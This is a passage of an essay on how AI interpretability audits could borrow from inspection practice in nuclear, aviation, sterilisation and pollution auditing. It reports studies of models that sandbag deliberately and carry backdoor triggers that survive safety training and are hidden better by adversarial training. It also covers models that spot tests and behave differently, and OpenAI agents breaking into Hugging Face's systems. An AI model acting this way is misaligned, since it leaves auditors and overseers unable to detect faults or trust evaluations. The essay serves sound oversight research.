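On the other hand, researchers sometimes make planted behaviours harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's developers trained their models not to disclose planted behaviours, whereas simple questioning might expose a natural fault. Crude training can also damage a model in ways that interfere with the tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens tended to recover habits better from those that had kept more of their general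 knowledge. The way behaviours were planted may therefore explain some of the tools' failures to find them.

Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform on purpose, so the models had no need to reason about it. They suggest that a model that developed the habit by itself might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal it, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the auditors' methods.

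Planted behaviours are probably easier to find by reading activations than natural ones, because more realistic training methods mostly produced models that were harder to read. But Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, and nobody knows how large the difference is in the models that companies release. If auditors were half as likely to find a natural behaviour as a planted one, the 47 percent in the example would fall to 23.5 percent. The chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result would then rise from 5.6 to 7.8 percent, even with no false alarms.

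## Which repairs from other industries could work for AI audits

After the blind trials of the 1980s, the American nuclear industry changed how it approves inspectors. Other industries changed how often they inspect, what they rely on besides inspection, and who pays the inspector. Parts of each repair could work for AI audits, but some repairs depend on facts about metal or microbes that have no equivalent in a language model.

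### Testing the inspectors

To make ultrasonic inspection reliable, the American inspection code of 1970 set detailed rules about beam angles, equipment checks and what to record. According to the NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, inspectors who followed the rules still missed leaking cracks. In the early 1980s, government researchers gave teams better probes, an improved procedure and training in how to recognise cracks, but blind tests showed little improvement. ASME, which publishes the code, then added a practical exam in 1989. Power companies set up the Performance Demonstration Initiative (PDI) in 1991 to run the exam, and in 1999 the NRC made it compulsory in stages.

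The exam tests procedures and equipment as well as people. A procedure must first be shown capable of finding every flaw in a large set, sometimes of nearly 100 flaws. Each candidate then uses it on a smaller set without knowing where the flaws are. The pass mark depends on the number of flaws, and there is a separate limit on false alarms. The table shows how often two imaginary inspectors would pass the detection part.

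| Pass mark | Inspector who finds 50% of flaws | Inspector who finds 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 93% |
| 14 out of 20 | 6% | 99.8% |

All three versions keep out most weak inspectors, but the shortest also fails many good ones. The code permits this because measuring each person's skill precisely would have taken too many specimens. But it does not account for retakes. PDI allows three attempts a year, which give the weaker inspector in the table about a 16 percent chance of passing the ten-flaw version.

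In *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, NRC staff members Cumblidge and D'Agostino used exam results from 2011 to 2014 to estimate how well the qualified inspectors could detect flaws. Depending on the exam, 48 to 81 percent of candidates using manual methods passed on the first attempt, and 80 to 100 percent passed within three. Cumblidge and D'Agostino calculated that qualified inspectors would find roughly 75 to 85 percent of flaws in a laboratory, and considered this a cautious estimate.

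Inspectors who look for one kind of stress-corrosion crack must retake a qualification test every three years, and only 57 percent of those using manual methods passed the retest on their first attempt. This worried people at the NRC because these inspectors had all passed before. But an inspector who finds 74 percent of flaws will pass the ten-flaw version of the test only half the time, so one failure is weak evidence that their earlier work was bad, and one pass is weak evidence that they are excellent.

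Detection seems to have improved. NRC compared PDI results up to 2001 with the three pipe trials of the 1980s, and PDI candidates did better than the teams in all three. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) credits better training and procedures. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and some of the figures overstate inspectors' skill. The detection rate for candidates who passed comes from the exam they passed, so good luck on that exam inflates it. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2018), which put detection in reactor vessels above 80 percent, also gives a rate that includes candidates who failed, but only those who had missed a single flaw.

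General qualifications are a poor substitute for such an exam. In a British trial that EPRI describes, 16 well-qualified operators searched for 20 defects in industrial components, and each found between 30 and 70 percent of them. Even a specific exam does not guarantee good work in a plant. At the North Anna power station in Virginia, inspectors missed five cracks in a weld, which were found only when workers prepared the weld for repair. The NRC found problems with the probe design, the manual method and the practice specimen made for that site.

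This is probably the easiest repair for AI auditors to adopt. An examining body could keep a bank of models, some with planted behaviours and some without, and test each combination of auditor and tools on them. PDI's reactor-vessel specimens included eight steel plates that together weighed over 25 tonnes. Models cost far less to copy and send out, so examiners could use enough of them to measure an auditor's detection and false-alarm rates instead of just screening out the worst auditors.

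The bank would have to be secret. PDI keeps its test data confidential, and EPRI left individual results out of its graphs because a leak would "jeopardize the program". AuditBench is public, which helps research but makes it unsuitable as an exam. An AI auditor's training data might even include descriptions of the planted behaviours.

Each qualification would also have to be narrow, like those of PDI, which has separate exams for different materials and types of weld. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to recognise lies told by four language models that had been instructed to deceive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes with the most data and full access to the models' internals averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie, but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one case, where Llama changed its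 normal answer under pressure, the score was 0.49. These probes would have received nearly full marks on an exam that contained only instructed lies.

### Inspecting before a crack becomes dangerous

Aircraft engineers also plan for inspectors to miss cracks. Under *damage tolerance*, they assume, as NASA does, that a part already has a crack just too small for inspectors to find reliably, and calculate how many flights it would take to grow to a dangerous size. They then schedule several inspections within that number of flights. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, new types of aircraft have had to meet damage-tolerance requirements since 1978, and most large airliners have had to follow such inspection programmes since the 1980s.

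Suppose a crack takes 10,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous. Inspections every 5,000 flights give two chances to find it, and inspections every 2,500 give four. The extra chances help less if inspections miss the crack for the same reason, but the crack also becomes easier to see as it grows.

This method works only if inspectors can find cracks before they become dangerous. In 1988 many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up on an old Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, and part of the roof tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. *30 Years of Damage Tolerance* (Eastin and Mowery, 2009) reports that before the accident, the safety of older aircraft depended almost entirely on inspection. According to guidance on the website of AFGROW, a program for calculating crack growth, cracks only a millimetre long can disable the parts meant to stop a larger crack. Inspectors could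 find cracks that small, but searching so much of an aircraft for them would cost too much.

FAA guidance therefore does not let manufacturers rely on inspection alone where this kind of cracking is possible. They must show that it is unlikely to occur within the aircraft's approved life, replacing or modifying parts if necessary. Manufacturers can also set a limit on the working life of landing gear if damage tolerance is impractical for it.

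The inspection schedule is hard to copy for AI. A crack grows gradually before it becomes dangerous, but a model might acquire a bad goal in a single round of training, and nobody has measured how quickly one develops. Auditors could examine versions of a model saved during training, and researchers could plant faulty behaviours in models to measure how long a fault is detectable before it does harm. Without such measurements, any fixed interval between audits is a guess. Brundage and colleagues instead propose examining models after new releases or serious incidents. They would also review a company's management once or twice a year and monitor deployed systems continuously.

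It is more useful to assume that a fault has already escaped the inspectors. Anthropic made a similar assumption about Opus 4.6 when it relied on monitoring and security controls to contain rare faults. Aircraft manufacturers also make this assumption, and they are expected to back it up with tests of how cracks grow and how much strength a cracked part retains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a comparable test for AI, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which a company would direct a model to sabotage its research and see whether the monitoring caught it. If the monitoring failed, a clean interpretability audit would be a weak reason to go ahead, because auditors are likely to miss the rare faults that the monitoring is meant to contain.

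### Controlling the process

Manufacturers who sterilise medicines with steam often aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a live microorganism in each container. No practical test of the finished containers could confirm this, so they test the sterilising process by placing heat-resistant spores in the part of the load that heats most slowly. Selkon and colleagues did much the same in Newcastle.

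The required time follows from how fast the spores die. Suppose each minute at 121°C kills 90 percent of them. After six minutes, a million spores would be down to about one. After 12, the chance that even one had survived would be about one in a million. Once the manufacturer has validated the cycle, it checks that every production run matches the validated conditions. Since the 1980s, the FDA has let some manufacturers release steam-sterilised products based on these records, without a final sterility test.

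This calculation extends a straight line far beyond what anyone can measure, as Salk's did for the polio vaccine. It is safer than Salk's because the test uses the slowest-heating part of the load and unusually tough organisms, and because heat reaches microbes that a chemical might miss. It still depends on accurate instruments, as the faulty recorder in Newcastle showed.

AI developers can run something like a spore test by planting a bad behaviour in a model and checking whether their safety training removes it. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the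 fault better. Planted behaviours may be harder to remove than natural ones, but test spores are also harder to kill than most microbes, and a sterilising cycle still fails if they survive it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether people at AI companies understand the work they are responsible for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and an OpenAI researcher is quoted as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Under the proposal, independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole team's permission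 to release anything.

This would make it harder for staff to approve changes they did not understand, but nobody has yet shown that it makes models safer. The proposal does not expect staff to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour, because researchers do not know enough to do so. An engineer who understands an autoclave can calculate how many spores will survive a cycle, but an AI researcher could understand every step of a training run and still be unable to calculate the chance that it produced a hidden goal.

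### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the inspected company for work has a reason to report good news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy there and published the results in 2013.

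The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

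Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

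This is the best evidence for any of the repairs, because the researchers assigned factories at random and checked the auditors' readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether assigning auditors at random would have worked without the repeat measurements.

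AI companies mostly agree to audits voluntarily and negotiate the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the report left out, although these terms do not show that its findings were wrong.

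Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and jobs at the companies they audit. They warn that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may worry about losing future work or access. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditor in the company's place. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about which works best.

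Randomly assigning auditors to AI companies would be difficult at present. By one estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies. A regulator might have only two or three qualified teams to choose from.

Checking the auditors is also harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the chimney and measure the smoke again. A second auditor can repeat the first one's tests, but neither knows whether a released AI model has a hidden goal. Examiners could instead slip models with planted behaviours into an auditor's ordinary work, as researchers did with mammograms. This would catch careless auditors as well as dishonest ones, and measure how they perform when they don't know they are being tested. Independence alone would not help an honest auditor whose tools can't find the fault.

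### Stating what an audit covered

The limits of an inspection can get lost before anyone acts on the result, as happened with the 1996 inspection at Davis-Besse. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit report to list what the auditors examined, what they left out and why. They also want the report to give one of four assurance levels and state the conditions under which its findings would expire.

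| Level | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of sending prompts, plus some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with some access to internals and interviews with staff | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
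| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the computer hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though Brundage and colleagues say these estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

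Naming the system that was examined matters because a company may run dozens. An audit of its main public model could be accurate and still miss a riskier version that only its staff use. The audited model can also behave differently after the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

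The levels describe coverage and how far auditors have to trust the company, but not the probability of detection. A team with level 3 access could examine every model a company owns with tools that find only a quarter of hidden goals. Interpretability auditors would therefore need to report their results in blind trials as well as the audit's level.

Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the question. They varied a probe's access, its size and the number of examples it received. For measuring whether a simple model treated two groups differently, more examples and a larger probe helped much more than greater access did. This makes sense because the answer depends only on the model's outputs.

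Access to one layer of the model's activations raised the probes' average score for detecting instructed lies by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 training examples scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 examples but no activations (0.90). A probe with one layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. So an auditor who has to negotiate for access might gain a lot from asking for one layer. But on some unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access or more examples made the probes worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

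Readers may misunderstand an audit even when it is clearly labelled. Financial auditors have long distinguished "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, yet accounting researchers have found for decades that the public expects more from an audit than auditors promise. Putting an audit's limits in the same sentence as its finding may help, because anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes the limits. Brundage and colleagues give an example that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence".

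### How AI models differ from metal

Engineers know how steel cracks well enough to calculate when a part will fail. But damage tolerance ultimately depends on reports of real cracks from aircraft in service, which show whether the predictions were right, according to Defense Daily's *Interrelationship of Factors Supporting ‘Damage Tolerance’ Outlined*. AI auditors have neither a settled list of faults nor a comparable record of failures. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say the definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

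AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, and a detection rate measured on the first may not apply to the third. PDI's inspectors can requalify every three years because steel welds do not change much in that time.

Unlike metal, an AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, while people scored 0.92. Other researchers have trained models to do badly on selected tests of dangerous abilities. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during tests, and the solution was to measure their exhaust on ordinary roads. Auditors can similarly use records of real conversations, although these contain few examples of rare situations.

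In other ways, models are easier to inspect than metal. Every copy of a model is identical, so auditors avoid the problem of the Devonport bottles, where the tested bottles differed from the untested ones. Auditors can give copies to 50 teams at once, whereas the organisers of the reactor trials had to ship the same steel from one team to the next. They can also alter a copy's activations or retrain it until it stops working, and the original will be unharmed. After a suspicious answer, they can change one word in the prompt and run the model again, but investigators could not rerun Flight 232 with a different disk.

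These advantages make it easier to measure how good auditors are and to test explanations of behaviour that someone has already noticed. They help less in finding a goal that appears only in rare circumstances, because even a thousand copies will show no sign of it if none of them is given a prompt that triggers it. Identical copies also share every fault, so one that auditors miss could reach all of a model's users on the same day.

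### Whether auditors need to look inside

Some researchers think interpretability gets too much attention in decisions about AI safety. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that society has long trusted experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital can trust a surgeon without a theory of the surgeon's brain because it relies on exams, supervised practice and records of results, and it can withdraw the surgeon's permission to operate.

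They would approve AI in the same way, for a particular use rather than in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. Each use would need a defined scope, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring after release, a person or organisation responsible for it, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. A use that failed any of these conditions would not go ahead, however well it did on the others.

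Konrad and colleagues also cite evidence that understanding a model does not necessarily make it behave better. In a medical experiment, researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. Someone who examined only the model's internals would have overestimated its safety.

The comparison with surgeons works well for mistakes that people can see and correct, such as a wrongly refused loan. It is weaker for a model that might cause a disaster before anyone could withdraw its approval. Exams and supervised practice are useful because a surgeon who does well in them usually operates well afterwards. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results may predict little about its later behaviour.

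Internal evidence can help in such cases, as Konrad and colleagues accept. Goyal and colleagues imagined a dishonest company that answers an auditor's question by secretly giving the model's response to a different one. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. Its score rose as it saw more of the model's internals. The result shows that auditors cannot detect some faults from the outputs they see. But the models were small and simple, and the company did not try to fake the internals as well, so it remains unproven that auditors could catch a deceptive language model this way.

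The alternative also has gaps in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9 percent of documents for FDA-approved AI medical devices included a study to follow the device's performance after release. A regulator that stopped asking for internal evidence would rely on monitoring that may not exist for many products. Under the six conditions, good results from an interpretability audit could not make up for missing monitoring.
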